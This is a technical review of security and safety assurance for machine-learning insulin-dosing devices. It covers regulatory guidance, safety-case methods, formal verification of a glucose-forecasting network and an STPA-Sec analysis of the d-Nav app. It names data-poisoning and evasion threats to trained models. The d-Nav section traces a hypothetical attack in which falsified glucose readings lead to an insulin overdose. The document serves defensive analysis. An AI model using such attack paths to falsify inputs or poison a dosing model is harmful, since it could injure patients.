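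FDA's cybersecurity guidance does not help much with retraining. It lists algorithm changes that leave the software's architecture and connections alone as unlikely to affect cybersecurity, and retraining can fit that description. If such a change needs an application, the manufacturer can file a shorter set of security documents: a reference to its existing vulnerability plan, a statement about critical vulnerabilities and any it has fixed, and the bill of materials. None of these would reveal poisoned training data. FDA does say that it will consider known security concerns for any type of change, and its list gives general examples, not firm exemptions. Even so, a manufacturer would be wise to treat every new training set as a change that could affect security.

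Security also depends on how often a model learns. *Cybersecurity Risk Analysis for Medical Devices in the Era of Evolving Technologies* (Chase, Coley and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes locked models, which learn only during development, from adaptive ones, which keep learning in use. The manufacturer can test each version of a locked model against a fixed set of data, though this takes more work and delays improvements. An adaptive model can adjust to its user sooner, but it may be updated without the test that would have exposed an attack, and an attacker has more chances to feed it bad data. For an insulin controller that adapts to one person, those chances include every false reading it learns from.

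### Guidance on threats to trained models

The most specific American document on these threats is AAMI CR515:2025, from the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation, a standards body. According to ANSI's *AAMI CR515:2025*, the document supplements AAMI SW96, a general standard for managing security risk in medical devices, and covers only threats that are unique to machine learning or that affect it differently. CR515 applies from data collection through design and deployment to use and maintenance.

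Christian Espinosa, in *AAMI CR515:2025*, lists the threats it covers. His company sells security services to device makers, so he has an interest in making the list sound urgent, but the threats are familiar. Data poisoning and evasion attacks can change a dose directly. In model extraction, an attacker copies the model by studying its outputs. Model inversion and membership inference reveal information about the people in its training data. These three mainly threaten trade secrets and privacy, although a copied model can also help an attacker prepare an evasion attack. The last threat, compromise of the development pipeline, could corrupt a model before it reaches any patient.

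FDA's *Food and Drug Administration Modernization Act of 1997* (2026), a Federal Register notice, lists CR515 as entry 13-153, recognised from 19 February 2026. Manufacturers can cite conformity with a recognised document in an application, but recognition does not make the document compulsory or certify any product. In practice, the difference between optional and compulsory may be small. Eric Henry, a compliance adviser, told Alyx Arnett in an interview for the trade magazine *24×7* that he had seen FDA staff copy text from supposedly optional standards into letters about deficient applications.

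AAMI issued CR515 as a consensus report, which is quicker to produce than a full standard and has a lower bar for approval. Henry also told Arnett that CR515 does not make clear how its considerations fit into the design controls that manufacturers already follow, so companies may apply them very differently. A claim that "the device conforms to CR515" would therefore give a reviewer little information. The manufacturer would still have to state in the assurance case which threats the team modelled, what it assumed about the incoming data, and what happens if the model behaves differently after an update. Henry would use IEC 81001-5-1, an established standard for secure health software, as the base and add CR515 where it applies.

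FDA's guidance on AI in devices remains less settled. In January 2025 the agency published draft guidance on AI-enabled device software functions, which covers the whole life of a device and lists data poisoning and model evasion among the threats to address. Hogan Lovells' *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions*, written after the recognition of CR515, still calls it a draft. The law firm reports a "dramatic increase" in FDA's security questions about AI devices since then, including some about data poisoning and even some about products with nothing more than a single USB port. This is an impression from the firm's clients, and the firm gives no count, but it suggests that reviewers are not waiting for the final version.

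ISO's *Medical devices* gives safety guidance on applying ISO 14971 to machine learning without changing the standard's requirements. It covers risks from data management, unwanted bias, information security, training and testing. A manufacturer's safety guidance and security guidance could therefore both cover poisoned data. This overlap is useful if the safety and security teams share what they find, but the problem could go unaddressed if each team assumes that the other is dealing with it.

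Chase and colleagues at MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, reviewed the literature and interviewed manufacturers, hospitals, consultants and security companies. Engineers can find an error in ordinary software by rerunning it with the same inputs and following it step by step. Chase and colleagues point out that this is often impossible with a trained model, so a developer may fix a fault without knowing why it happened or being sure that the fix will always work. On this view, an assurance case should not claim that a model is free of a fault merely because the known examples no longer occur.

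They recommend four kinds of protection:

- Secure the whole learning environment, including the training data, labels, code and finished model, and keep the test data separate.
- Add guardrails that watch for unexpected inputs or behaviour, and test them with altered data and with experts who try to defeat them.
- Include the model in the ordinary software security programme, with its own place in the threat model and no more access to the rest of the system than it needs.
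- Examine security and liability before buying AI components from another company.

The list is sensible but general. Much of the advice on guardrails concerns large language models, for example the settings that control how varied their answers are. These have no equivalent in a small network that predicts glucose, which usually gives the same output for the same input. Chase and colleagues also treat contamination of the training data by test data as a form of poisoning, but the two need different evidence. Contamination makes a model look better than it is, which a clean test set corrects. A clean test set may still miss a change in the model's behaviour caused by poisoning if it contains no example of the situation the attacker chose.

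The material they had to draw on also includes little experience with insulin devices. Chase and colleagues count 1,039 radiology entries among the 1,357 on FDA's list of AI devices in September 2025, and in radiology a doctor usually looks at the image as well. They name calculating an insulin dose as an example of what AI could do, but report that manufacturers and hospitals are very careful about giving it a direct role in treatment.

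### The European Union and England

In the EU, these devices fall under both the Medical Device Regulation and the AI Act. The Regulation requires safety, risk management and protection against unauthorised access. The AI Act adds duties for AI that it classes as high-risk, which includes AI in any device that an independent body must assess before sale. The Regulation puts closed-loop treatment systems in its highest risk class, so an insulin controller that meets the Act's definition of AI would be high-risk.

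The Act's most relevant duties here are robustness, cybersecurity and human oversight. For robustness, the system must cope with errors and faults, using backup arrangements if necessary, and a system that keeps learning must not learn errors from its own earlier outputs. For cybersecurity, the Act requires measures, where appropriate, against poisoned training data, tampered pre-trained components and inputs designed to make a model err. Section 524B, by contrast, never mentions attacks on models. For human oversight, the people responsible must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard its output and stop it.

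Human oversight is difficult when a device doses its wearer overnight. The Act requires oversight measures in proportion to the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting, so it does not require anyone to approve each dose. A manufacturer could offer alarms, a dose limit and a stop button as its means of oversight, but it would have to show that a sleeping or confused wearer could still benefit from them.

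The EU has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026). The later date applies to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. When the duties take effect, a manufacturer can cover the AI Act and device law with one set of technical documents and one assessment. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed revising device law so that most of the AI Act's requirements would apply to medical devices only through device law.

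England is unusual in requiring a safety case for health software. Under the DCB0129 standard, the manufacturer of a health IT system appoints a clinical safety officer, who must be a registered clinician, and keeps a hazard log. It must also produce a clinical safety case report before releasing the system. A companion standard, DCB0160, makes the organisation that installs the system do the same for its own setting. This second case is valuable for software that advises on doses in a hospital, because the manufacturer cannot know how busy the ward is or who will check the advice.

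DCB0129 covers clinical harm, so an attack belongs in the hazard log if it could injure a patient. This resembles the security-informed safety approach, which also leaves out attacks that harm no one directly. The standard was also written for ordinary health software. A manufacturer can use it to argue that a trained model is safe, but it gives little guidance on which evidence would be convincing.

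### CASCADE: a security case inside a large company

Few manufacturers publish their assurance cases, so there is little evidence on what happens when a company tries to write one while keeping to its release schedule. Fransson, Andersson and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Role of Security Assurance Cases in Agile Medical Device Development*, studied this at a multinational pharmaceutical company with more than 50,000 employees. The product was an app that collects sensitive medical data from clinical trial participants. The company treats the app as a medical device, but it contains no machine-learning controller and sets no doses.

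The researchers used CASCADE, a method for building security cases that came from the car industry. It starts from assets, the parts of a system worth protecting, and divides the argument into blocks. Applied to the unauthenticated glucose link above, a case might contain:

- White hat block: glucose readings are an asset, and the security goal is that nobody can alter them unnoticed.
- Black hat block: a nearby attacker could send the controller false readings by radio.
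- Resolver block: the team chooses to reduce this risk instead of accepting or transferring it, and requires every reading to carry proof of its origin.
- Evidence: test results show that the controller rejects readings without that proof.
- Generic sub-case: the company trains its developers in security, a claim that it can reuse for other products.

CASCADE also includes quality claims, which most security cases lack. Some are that the team has found all the relevant assets or threats, and others are that the evidence is good enough. In the example, a quality claim might be that the team checked every route by which a reading can enter the controller. This addresses completeness directly, although the claim's reliability depends on how thoroughly the team searched.

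Fransson and colleagues practised first on a small web server, then interviewed two software leads and the company's coordinator for compliance with rules on software as a medical device. They built a partial case for the app with the company's engineers, working down from the assets to the evidence. They compared CASCADE with seven standards and guidance documents, interviewed the coordinator again, and held two focus groups. Six employees discussed how to maintain a case, and four of them discussed whether such cases suited medical devices.

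Employees in the study proposed 17 uses for a security case, 15 from the coordinator and two from the second focus group. Some concerned regulators, such as showing that the company had considered every relevant aspect of security. Within the company, a test manager could use the case to work out what to test, a project manager could use it to judge whether a product was ready for release, and a new project could reuse claims from an old one. The study did not follow any of these uses in practice, but they suggest that a case written during development could be useful to the company before an inspector saw it.

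The company would need to make two changes to fit the case into its way of working. It develops software in short cycles, and a group of six roles, none of them in security, must approve each new feature before development starts and again before release. The focus group proposed adding a security architect, who would check at the first approval that the case included any new asset the feature introduced. At the second, the approval group would release the feature only if the developers had updated the case. These checks would keep the case up to date as the product changes, since a new component can invalidate claims that were previously true.

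The link to safety is simpler and weaker than Johnson's. The company already rates risks to patients on a five-point scale, coloured from green to red. The participants proposed colouring the matching claims in the security case, so that a reader could see which ones affected patient safety. This would take almost no extra work, because the ratings already exist. But red would show only that the harm could be serious, not which hazard was involved or which safety argument would fail if the claim proved false. Fransson and colleagues left the connection to fault trees and other safety methods for later research.

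The researchers conclude that security cases suit the medical domain and that CASCADE can meet the requirements of standards such as ISO 14971, but their evidence supports a more modest claim. The comparison shows that each standard contains requirements that some part of CASCADE could help to satisfy, but no regulator assessed the partial case. One coordinator supplied most of the uses and was the only person to check some of the results. The participants had learned about security cases mainly from the researchers, who acknowledge that this may have biased the answers. The company was already used to documenting safety in detail while releasing software often, an advantage that smaller firms may lack. Nobody measured how many hours the case took to write or maintain, or whether it uncovered a vulnerability that the company's existing process had missed.

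## A safety case for a neural network that predicts blood glucose

The CASCADE study produced part of a security case for an app without a trained model. In *Towards Developing Safety Assurance Cases for Learning-Enabled Medical Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022), Bagheri, Lamp and colleagues at the University of Virginia instead wrote a safety case, with very little about security, for an artificial pancreas that uses a neural network to predict glucose. They knew of no earlier case for medical machine learning that included evidence from a concrete application, so they trained a network and checked it against their own requirements. Its average error was very low, but it failed the first version of every physiological requirement they could test.

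### Arguing about the forecast and the dose separately

The network forecasts glucose over the next 30 minutes, and a conventional algorithm uses the forecast to set the dose. The top claim is that the whole controller is safe and effective in treating the patient. To support it, Bagheri and colleagues use assume-guarantee reasoning, following a pattern that Kaur and colleagues proposed in 2020. The engineer shows that one component is safe provided its inputs meet some condition, then shows separately that whatever supplies those inputs meets the condition. Here that gives two claims:

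- Assuming that the glucose forecasts are accurate, the dose algorithm is sufficiently safe and effective.
- The network that makes the forecasts is sufficiently safe and effective.

The split lets engineers analyse the dose algorithm as conventional software, using a simple description of the forecasts in place of the network. If the manufacturer retrains the network, the first argument still holds as long as the new forecasts meet the condition.

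However, both halves must use the same definition of "accurate". A dose algorithm that is safe when every forecast is within 12 mg/dL of the true value might be unsafe when the error only averages 12 mg/dL. The case doesn't specify which bound the dose algorithm needs, and its evidence about the network is an average. Doses also change the glucose levels that the network later forecasts. The training data came from a basic controller that gave background and mealtime doses, so the network may be less accurate with a controller that doses differently.

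The case lists ten detailed requirements for the controller, such as suspending insulin when actual or predicted readings fall below a threshold. It assumes that medical experts have examined them, but two of them suggest that this still has to happen. One requires glucose to stay between 70 and 180 mg/dL at all times, although personalised MPC kept it in that range only 74.4% of the time in the trial described earlier. Another, as printed, requires the controller to infuse additional insulin while glucose is below its target. This is presumably the opposite of what was intended, since a controller that followed it could cause a dangerous overdose.

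### AMLAS and the argument about the network

The team builds the network's safety case on AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method that Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues at the University of York set out in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021). Its six stages are scoping the component's safety role, setting its requirements, managing the data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it. Developers build the safety argument alongside the model, using ready-made GSN patterns. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies AMLAS to emergency braking for pedestrians, counts 34 pieces of safety evidence that the process should produce.

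According to *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023), AMLAS covers offline supervised learning, in which developers train a model on labelled examples before release. An insulin controller that keeps learning from its wearer would need more than AMLAS. AMLAS also bases its safety requirements on performance and robustness, with no separate category for security.

In the glucose case, the argument about the network runs as follows:

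1. The network is safe if both its development and its deployment are safe. The team leaves the deployment claim undeveloped.
2. Its development is safe if the requirements for the network are a valid translation of what the device needs, and the network satisfies them.
3. The network satisfies them if it meets its performance and robustness requirements. Side arguments about the training process and the data add confidence.

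The letter P marks several points in the diagram where the argument could cover either one patient or a population. People differ in their sensitivity to insulin, so a threshold that is safe for one may be wrong for another. The example uses a population.

The main performance requirement is accuracy. Eight more requirements come from physiology, such as that meals affect glucose, that insulin lowers it, and that insulin takes time to act. These partly make up for the lack of a full specification. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that traditional safety cases fit generative AI badly because developers discover what a model can do only after training it. This problem is milder for a glucose network because its inputs and outputs are fixed, and its developers can at least require its forecasts to be consistent with basic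 physiology.

### A small network and twenty simulated patients

The network's 36 inputs are the glucose, insulin and meal intake values for each of the past 12 five-minute steps. It has three layers of 8, 8 and 6 neurons, with about 420 adjustable values in total, and its six outputs are glucose forecasts for the next six steps. Bagheri and colleagues kept it small because larger networks are harder to verify, and the other sizes they tried had very similar average errors.

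The team simulated all of its patient data with Simglucose, a version of the UVA/Padova simulator, which the FDA has accepted as a model of type 1 diabetes. They simulated 30 patients for 40 days with randomly timed meals, then removed ten patients, including half of the children, because their simulated glucose had gone below zero. Removing impossible values is sensible, but these were probably also the patients with the most low readings, which a network needs to learn from if it is to help prevent hypoglycaemia.

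AMLAS groups data requirements under four desiderata. Relevant data resemble what the device will encounter in use, and complete data cover the full range of situations. Accurate data contain correct records, and balanced data have comparable numbers of samples for the different groups and conditions.

| Desideratum | Example requirement | Result for the simulated data |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Samples represent the users' age, sex and ethnicity | Not met for a device for all patients: no elderly people, sex and ethnicity uncertain |
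| Completeness | Samples include varied meals and exercise | Partly met: no exercise |
| Accuracy | Sensor readings and insulin doses are correctly recorded | Met, because the simulator models both sensor and pump |
| Balance | Comparable numbers of samples | Not met: 99.75% of samples were in the healthy range |

Only 0.11% of the samples were low and 0.14% were high. If those percentages apply to the roughly 230,000 entries left after the removals, the network had about 250 low readings to learn from, or 21 hours of low glucose across 20 patients. The team still considers that the data meet a requirement to include patients with frequent hypoglycaemia, hyperglycaemia and ketoacidosis, but a reviewer could reasonably disagree.

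### Physiology as formulas

A computer can check a requirement only if someone writes it as a statement about the network's inputs and outputs. Let g₁ to g₁₂ be the past hour's glucose values, m₁ to m₁₂ the meal intake at each step, and f₁ to f₆ the forecasts. In this notation, Bagheri and colleagues limit how fast glucose can change by requiring that

|gᵢ₊₁ − gᵢ| ≤ Δ for every i from 1 to 11 ⇒ |fⱼ₊₁ − fⱼ| ≤ Δ for every j from 1 to 5

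The arrow means "implies". If no two neighbouring readings differ by more than Δ, no two neighbouring forecasts may either. The requirement that meals affect glucose becomes

mᵢ ≥ β for some i from 1 to 12 ⇒ fⱼ ≥ ρ for some j from 1 to 6

If the patient ate at least β at any point in the past hour, at least one forecast must reach ρ.

Both formulas are weaker than the sentences they translate. The first does not compare the last reading with the first forecast, so a network could pass even if its first forecast were 100 mg/dL above the last reading. A network that always forecast 250 mg/dL would satisfy the second for any ρ up to 250, even though meals had no effect on its forecasts. To capture the effect of a meal, the formula would have to compare forecasts with and without one. Two other requirements, one about the delay before insulin acts and one about when its concentration peaks, have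 identical formulas. The safety case bases its claim that the translation is valid on an "exact mapping" between the two lists, and a reviewer would have good reason to challenge that mapping.

### What formal verification found

Formal verification tries to prove that a property holds for every input in a stated region, such as every possible hour of readings between 130 and 180 mg/dL, whereas ordinary testing runs the network on only a sample of inputs. Such proofs are possible because a trained network is a fixed series of calculations. The verifier uses the limits on the inputs to calculate limits on each neuron's output. If these are too loose to show whether the property holds, it divides the region into smaller regions and checks each one.

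In the most common design, each hidden neuron is either off or passes on its total. The small network's 16 hidden neurons therefore have at most 2¹⁶, or 65,536, combinations of on and off. A network with 192 hidden neurons has up to 2¹⁹², about 6 × 10⁵⁷. Verifiers can rule out most combinations without examining them one by one, but larger networks are still much harder to verify.

At first, Bagheri and colleagues let each input take any value between the lowest and highest in their data and chose thresholds from the literature, including a Δ of 40 mg/dL per five minutes. All the properties failed. The team then narrowed the ranges and changed the thresholds by trial and error. They also checked a larger network, with 128 and 64 neurons in its first two layers. These are the results they published:

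| Glucose over the past hour (mg/dL) | Other condition | Property of the forecast (mg/dL) | Small network | Larger network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130–180 | None | Changes by at most 20 per step | Holds | Holds, using a second verifier |
| 109–180 | None | Changes by at most 20 per step | Holds | Holds, after 16 days of computing |
| 212–230 | Insulin at the first step | At most 230 after 30 minutes | Fails | Holds |
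| 211–220 | Insulin at the last step | At most 230 after 30 minutes | Holds | Holds |
| 212–222 | Insulin at the last step | Below 220 after 30 minutes | Holds | Fails |
| Exactly 180 | Meal at the last step | Above 210 after 30 minutes | Fails | Holds |
| Exactly 180 | Meal at the last step | Above 200 after 30 minutes | Holds | Holds |
| 180–183 | Meal at the last step | Above 200 after 30 minutes | Fails | Holds |

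Some of these results cover very little. Where glucose is exactly 180, all 36 inputs have fixed values, so running the network once would give the same answer. None of the published results starts below 109 mg/dL, so none is a proof about hypoglycaemia. In the first two rows, insulin and meal values vary from 0 to 1. If these values are scaled, the ranges cover everything in the data, but if they are in the same units as the other rows, the ranges exclude any substantial meal.

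The failure in the last row is hard to interpret. Letting the readings vary by just 3 mg/dL brought at least one forecast down to 200 or below. This could be a fault in the network, or it could be a reasonable response to glucose drifting down from 183 to 180, in which case the property is wrong. Verification cannot determine which explanation is right, and the team acknowledges that choosing thresholds requires physicians.

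Adjusting a property until the network passes also weakens the proof as evidence, because the result, though mathematically true, describes only what this network happens to do. A manufacturer could avoid this by having clinicians fix the ranges first, then reporting how much of patients' time falls within the ranges for which the verifier could prove the property. Retraining would require new proofs, since a property that held for one network often failed for the other. Sixteen days of computing might be acceptable for a yearly update, but not for a model that adapts to its wearer every night.

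### Why a low average error is not enough

The case measures accuracy by root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared error. The network's RMSE was 3.03 mg/dL, below the limit of 12 mg/dL that the team took from earlier work.

Rare situations barely affect this figure. Suppose the test data had the same 0.11% share of low readings as the whole dataset, and the network was perfect on everything else. Its error on every low reading could then be

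√(3.03² / 0.0011) ≈ 91 mg/dL

and the overall score would still be 3.03. The network could forecast 145 when the true value was 54, and the controller might respond with insulin. With the limit of 12 mg/dL, the error on low readings could reach about 360 mg/dL. Nothing suggests that the network was this bad, but the average cannot rule it out. A separate error figure for low glucose would have been much more informative.

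The score also measures agreement with a simulator. For a real glucose sensor, an average error of about 12% is acceptable, or about 14 mg/dL at a glucose level of 120 mg/dL. A forecast within 3 mg/dL is more precise than the measurements a real device would work from.

The first round of checks limited the steps between readings only for the rate-of-change property. The other checks allowed combinations that no body could produce, such as glucose swinging from its lowest to its highest value every five minutes. A failed proof in those checks does not mean that a patient would come to harm in ordinary use. It matters more for security, because an attacker can send such readings.

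### Proofs for another drug

The closest recent work on verifying a dosing network is for vancomycin, an antibiotic that is toxic at high concentrations. *Vancomycert* (2026), from the universities of Southampton and Edinburgh, describes a network trained on synthetic doses like those a clinician might choose. A simplified patient model tracks the drug's concentration, body temperature and white blood cell count. The researchers verified a property of the network that implies automated dosing never raises the concentration above its upper limit, however long treatment lasts.

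A simplified example, with equations that are not the paper's own, shows how one property can cover unlimited time. Let c be the concentration just after a dose, L the limit, r the fraction of the drug left when the next dose is due, and d(c) the rise in concentration that the network's next dose causes. Suppose a verifier proves that

d(c) ≤ L − r × c for every c from 0 to L

The next concentration is r × c + d(c), which then cannot exceed L. The same reasoning applies to every later dose, so a patient who starts below the limit stays below it.

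*Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) also uses a vancomycin device as a case study. It separates the safety of the whole system from the property of the network, much as the glucose case does, but its system argument is a mathematical proof. An interactive theorem prover, a program that checks each step of a proof, would reject the argument if its two halves used different conditions. This would prevent the ambiguity over "accurate" in the glucose case.

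Insulin dosing is harder to prove safe than vancomycin dosing. A network that never gave vancomycin would never exceed the limit, so the vancomycin proof needs a separate argument that the treatment works. Too little insulin is itself a hazard, so a proof for insulin would have to show that glucose stays between two limits despite meals, exercise and the slow action of each dose.

*SENTIL* (2026) presents a tool that checks the probability that a system meets a requirement over time, and applies it to a whole simulated insulin loop rather than a network alone. The requirement was at least a 99.9% probability that glucose would stay between 70 and 180 mg/dL for 24 hours. For some combinations of patient and sensor characteristics, the loop failed the requirement because glucose rose above 180 mg/dL after meals with a probability of 0.043, 43 times the 0.001 allowed. The random sensor noise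 in the simulation had a standard deviation of at most 2 mg/dL, which is small for a real sensor.

### The neural-network artificial pancreas trial

Another group at the University of Virginia has tested a neural network on people. The network implemented the university's existing MPC algorithm and set the insulin dose itself. The trial protocol, *Adaptive Motif-Based Control (AMBC)* (2023), says the trial was meant to test safety and feasibility, and notes three earlier randomised trials of the original algorithm. According to Veeva's *Neural Net Artificial Pancreas (NAP)*, a copy of the trial's registry entry, 15 participants were to use each controller for 18 hours, in random order and without blinding.

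Al-Dhaleai and colleagues report that glucose was in range 86.1% of the time with the network and 87.5% with the original, a difference of 15 minutes over 18 hours. Glucose was below 70 mg/dL 1.9% of the time with the network and 1.8% with the original. The network needed one-sixth of the original's computation, which UVA Health suggests could let it run on a device with little computing power, such as the pump.

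The trial provides evidence from real bodies, sensors and pumps, which the glucose case lacks. This evidence can replace some of the simulator's assumptions, but the trial is far too short to measure rare harm. Fifteen people for 18 hours is about 11 patient-days. Even if nobody had a severe episode, the trial could not rule out, at 95% confidence, a rate of one every four patient-days. The invented example in the previous section had one harmful event in 2,000,000 patient-days. By the same calculation, supporting a rate that low would take about 6,000,000 patient-days without an event, or 50,000 users for four months. The trial also did not test deliberate attacks, and its results would not automatically apply to a retrained network.

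Copying an existing algorithm allows a different argument. If the network always gives nearly the same dose as the original, much of the evidence for the original should apply to the network too. A follow-up, *Miniaturized Neural Networks for Deploying Fully Closed Loop Insulin Delivery Systems* (2025), tested a smaller network called AIDANET in six adults for a week. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, a systematic review, reports that 99% of AIDANET's small automatic doses were within 0.0317 units of the original algorithm's. There were no deviations when glucose was below 70 mg/dL, where extra insulin is most dangerous.

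At one dose every five minutes, the remaining 1% would be about three doses a day. The argument depends on how large those differences can be. The comparison used past data, so it cannot establish the largest possible difference. A verifier might be able to prove a limit for a stated range of inputs. Even a perfect copy would share the original's weaknesses, including any tendency to act on a false reading.

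### Security and deployment

Bagheri and colleagues mention security only as an example of a "peripheral" requirement on the controller's platform, such as a smartphone, alongside reliability and usability. But their main argument depends on security. The dose algorithm is safe if the forecasts are accurate, and the forecasts can be accurate only if the readings are true. An attacker who replaces the readings makes that last assumption false without altering the neural network or the dose algorithm.

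Suppose a wearer's glucose is steady at 75 mg/dL but the controller receives a steady reading of 170. The network forecasts about 170, which is a good forecast given those readings. The readings are within the verified range of 109 to 180, and the forecast changes by less than 20 mg/dL per step, so the proof still holds. The controller may then give insulin to someone who is close to hypoglycaemia.

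The case therefore needs another claim, that the readings reflect the wearer's actual glucose. Tests of sensor accuracy would help rule out wrong readings caused by faults, and evidence that the controller authenticates its sensor would help rule out those caused by attacks. A link like those in Johnson's pump example could connect the authentication evidence to the security case.

Formal verification could still contribute to a security argument, because a proof covers every input in a specified region, including inputs that an attacker picks. It would be useful to prove that changing each glucose reading by up to 5 mg/dL cannot move the forecast by more than a stated amount. The glucose case does not include such a property, and its robustness requirements concern different patients, meals and exercise. The team suggests checking robustness by measuring the error on a separate virtual patient,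 but gives no result.

The deployment claim would have to cover what happens when readings stop arriving, the wearer changes sensors, or the network is used in a situation unlike its training data. The controller is required to interrupt treatment safely if trustworthy control is not guaranteed, but the case does not explain how the controller would detect this condition. An independent limit on the dose could help. Until someone develops the deployment claim, the argument cannot support its top claim, however well the network performs.

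The team also leaves open how to trace a failed property to its cause, which could lie in the network's structure or its training data. For security, the cause matters as much as the failure. A network might forecast low glucose badly because it had only 250 examples, or because someone had altered them in a way that passed every data check. The verifier would report the same failure in both cases.

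## Tracing attacks to patient harm in an insulin-dosing adviser

The glucose network's safety case included no claim that the readings the network receives are true. Researchers have worked out how false readings could harm patients who use d-Nav, an insulin-dosing adviser already on the market.

FDA cleared d-Nav in February 2019 as a drug-dose calculator. Its maker, Hygieia, intends it for adults with type 2 diabetes. The patient types a glucose reading into a phone app, or a linked meter sends it through the cloud, and the app recommends the next insulin dose. According to FDA's clearance summary, which Innolitics reproduces, the app can change its recommendations without the prescriber's agreement.

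The clinical evidence for d-Nav is encouraging but of little use for assessing attacks. NICE's *d-Nav insulin management app for type 2 diabetes* (2022) describes a randomised trial with 181 participants. HbA1c, a measure of average glucose over about three months, fell by 1 percentage point with d-Nav and by 0.3 points without it, and hypoglycaemia was about equally common in both groups. All the studies that NICE reviewed used an older handheld device with a built-in meter, so they provide no evidence about the cloud link between the meter and the app, which an attacker could use.

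Outsiders do not know what kind of model d-Nav uses. *Systematically Assessing the Security Risks of AI/ML-enabled Connected Healthcare Systems* (Elnawawy, Hallajiyan and colleagues, 2024) lists two types of neural network. *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices* (Mitra, Hallajiyan and colleagues, 2025) lists reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. FDA's summary mentions only comparing glucose trends with a target range, which simple rules could also do. This uncertainty matters less for attacks that falsify glucose readings than for other attacks, because any sensible dosing method would tend to recommend more insulin when glucose appears high.

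### STPA-Sec, step by step

STPA-Sec is the security version of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). An analyst using it treats an accident as a failure of control, in which the system did not keep the treatment within safe limits. This can happen even if no component breaks. The method has five steps:

1. **Losses.** The analyst names the outcomes that nobody will accept. For d-Nav, the main one is the patient's death or serious injury.
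2. **Hazards.** The analyst lists the states that can lead to a loss, such as the patient having taken more insulin than they need.
3. **Control structure.** The analyst draws the people and components as a set of loops, showing who or what gives each command and what information comes back.
4. **Unsafe control actions.** For each command, the analyst asks when giving it, withholding it, mistiming it or stopping it too soon or too late would create a hazard. One example is recommending a large dose when glucose is low.
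5. **Scenarios and constraints.** The analyst works out how an attacker could cause each unsafe action, then writes the rules that the design must enforce to prevent it.

d-Nav's control structure has five main parts when the patient uses a linked meter:

- The meter measures glucose and sends the reading to its own cloud server.
- That server passes the reading to d-Nav's dosing software, which runs on the phone or partly in the cloud.
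- The phone shows the recommended dose and collects other information, such as meal times.
- The patient reads the recommendation and injects the insulin. This changes the next glucose reading and closes the loop.
- The physician sets the starting dose and treatment plan through a website, and can later view the readings and recommendations.

*SAM* (Hallajiyan, Dharmalingam and colleagues) identifies six places in this structure where false data could enter: the meter, its Wi-Fi link, the connection between its server and the dosing software, the phone's link to that software, a database and the phone's operating system. The paper's diagram for d-Nav leaves out the physician, which is a significant omission because the physician sets the prescription that every later dose builds on. An attacker who changed that prescription would not need to falsify any readings.

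### From a home router to hypoglycaemia

Hallajiyan and colleagues followed one attack through the system. They chose hypoglycaemia as the hazard and "injecting excess insulin" as the unsafe control action. In outline, the chain is:

1. The patient's home router has a published vulnerability that nobody has patched.
2. An attacker uses it to enter the home network and alters glucose readings on their way to the meter's server.
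3. The dosing software receives a reading that is too high and recommends too much insulin.
4. The patient trusts the recommendation and takes the dose.
5. The patient's glucose falls dangerously low.

The researchers did not carry out this attack. They assumed that the router was vulnerable, that the software would respond as described, and that the patient would set an insulin pump to give the dose. But according to ADCES's *d-Nav by Hygieia*, the app recommends a dose for injection.

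As a hypothetical example, suppose a patient's glucose before dinner is 80 mg/dL, but the software receives a reading of 230 and so recommends 22 units of insulin instead of 14. If each unit lowers this patient's glucose by about 20 mg/dL, the eight extra units would lower it by a further 160 mg/dL. Someone who would otherwise have ended the evening at 130 would be heading for severe hypoglycaemia.

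d-Nav's safeguards would not reliably stop this. ADCES reports that the app makes no recommendation when a reading is low, but in this attack the app never receives the low reading. Hygieia told NICE that d-Nav also stops dose changes if the total daily dose exceeds a threshold set by the healthcare professional. This check is better because it does not depend on glucose readings. However, if the threshold were 80 units a day and the patient normally took 60, the eight extra units would pass.

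Human review has a similar weakness. The physician can see the patient's readings, and Muoio reports in *Hygieia's cloud-based insulin titration app wins 510(k) clearance* that a small team of health professionals at Hygieia also helps to produce recommendations. If the physician and the team see only the altered readings, the larger dose will look reasonable. If an attacker sent false readings over several days, the recommended doses could stay too high for a while after the attack stopped, because d-Nav also uses past readings to update the patient's standing instructions.

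Only the patient can easily compare the app's reading with the meter's. If the meter shows 80 and the app shows 230, something is wrong. Patients who type in their own readings make this comparison without trying, so an attacker would have to alter the data after entry, on the phone or later in the chain. Patients with a linked meter may never look at its screen.

The last step of STPA-Sec turns these observations into constraints. One could require d-Nav to confirm that a reading came from the patient's meter, and that nobody has changed it since, before using it. Another could require the app to show the patient the reading behind each recommendation and, for any large increase in dose, ask them to check that reading against the meter. Each constraint can become a goal in the safety case, linked, as in SSAF, to the security evidence that supports it.

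### What fault trees and failure-mode analysis would miss

In the router attack, the meter measures correctly, the server forwards what it receives, the software calculates a suitable dose for the reading it was given, and the patient follows the instructions. This makes the attack easy to miss when analysts look for broken parts.

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a team takes each component in turn and lists the ways it can fail, the effects of each failure and how someone would notice it. An FMEA of d-Nav would probably include a meter that reads too high, with regular meter checks as the safeguard, but a meter under this attack would pass those checks. The router might not appear in the FMEA because Hygieia neither makes nor supplies it.

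Rating components separately can also hide risks that depend on a combination of weaknesses. Elnawawy and colleagues give the example of an attacker who can read an insulin pump's commands but cannot change them. On its own, this access is a minor privacy problem. But if the attacker can also alter glucose readings, they can use the pump's commands to choose false readings that do more harm.

A fault tree can include an attack, such as the malicious commands event in Johnson's pump tree. An analyst could add "false reading reaches the dosing software" to a tree for d-Nav, but would have to think of it without prompting from the method. The event's probability would also be hard to estimate, and estimating probabilities is one of the main reasons for building a fault tree.

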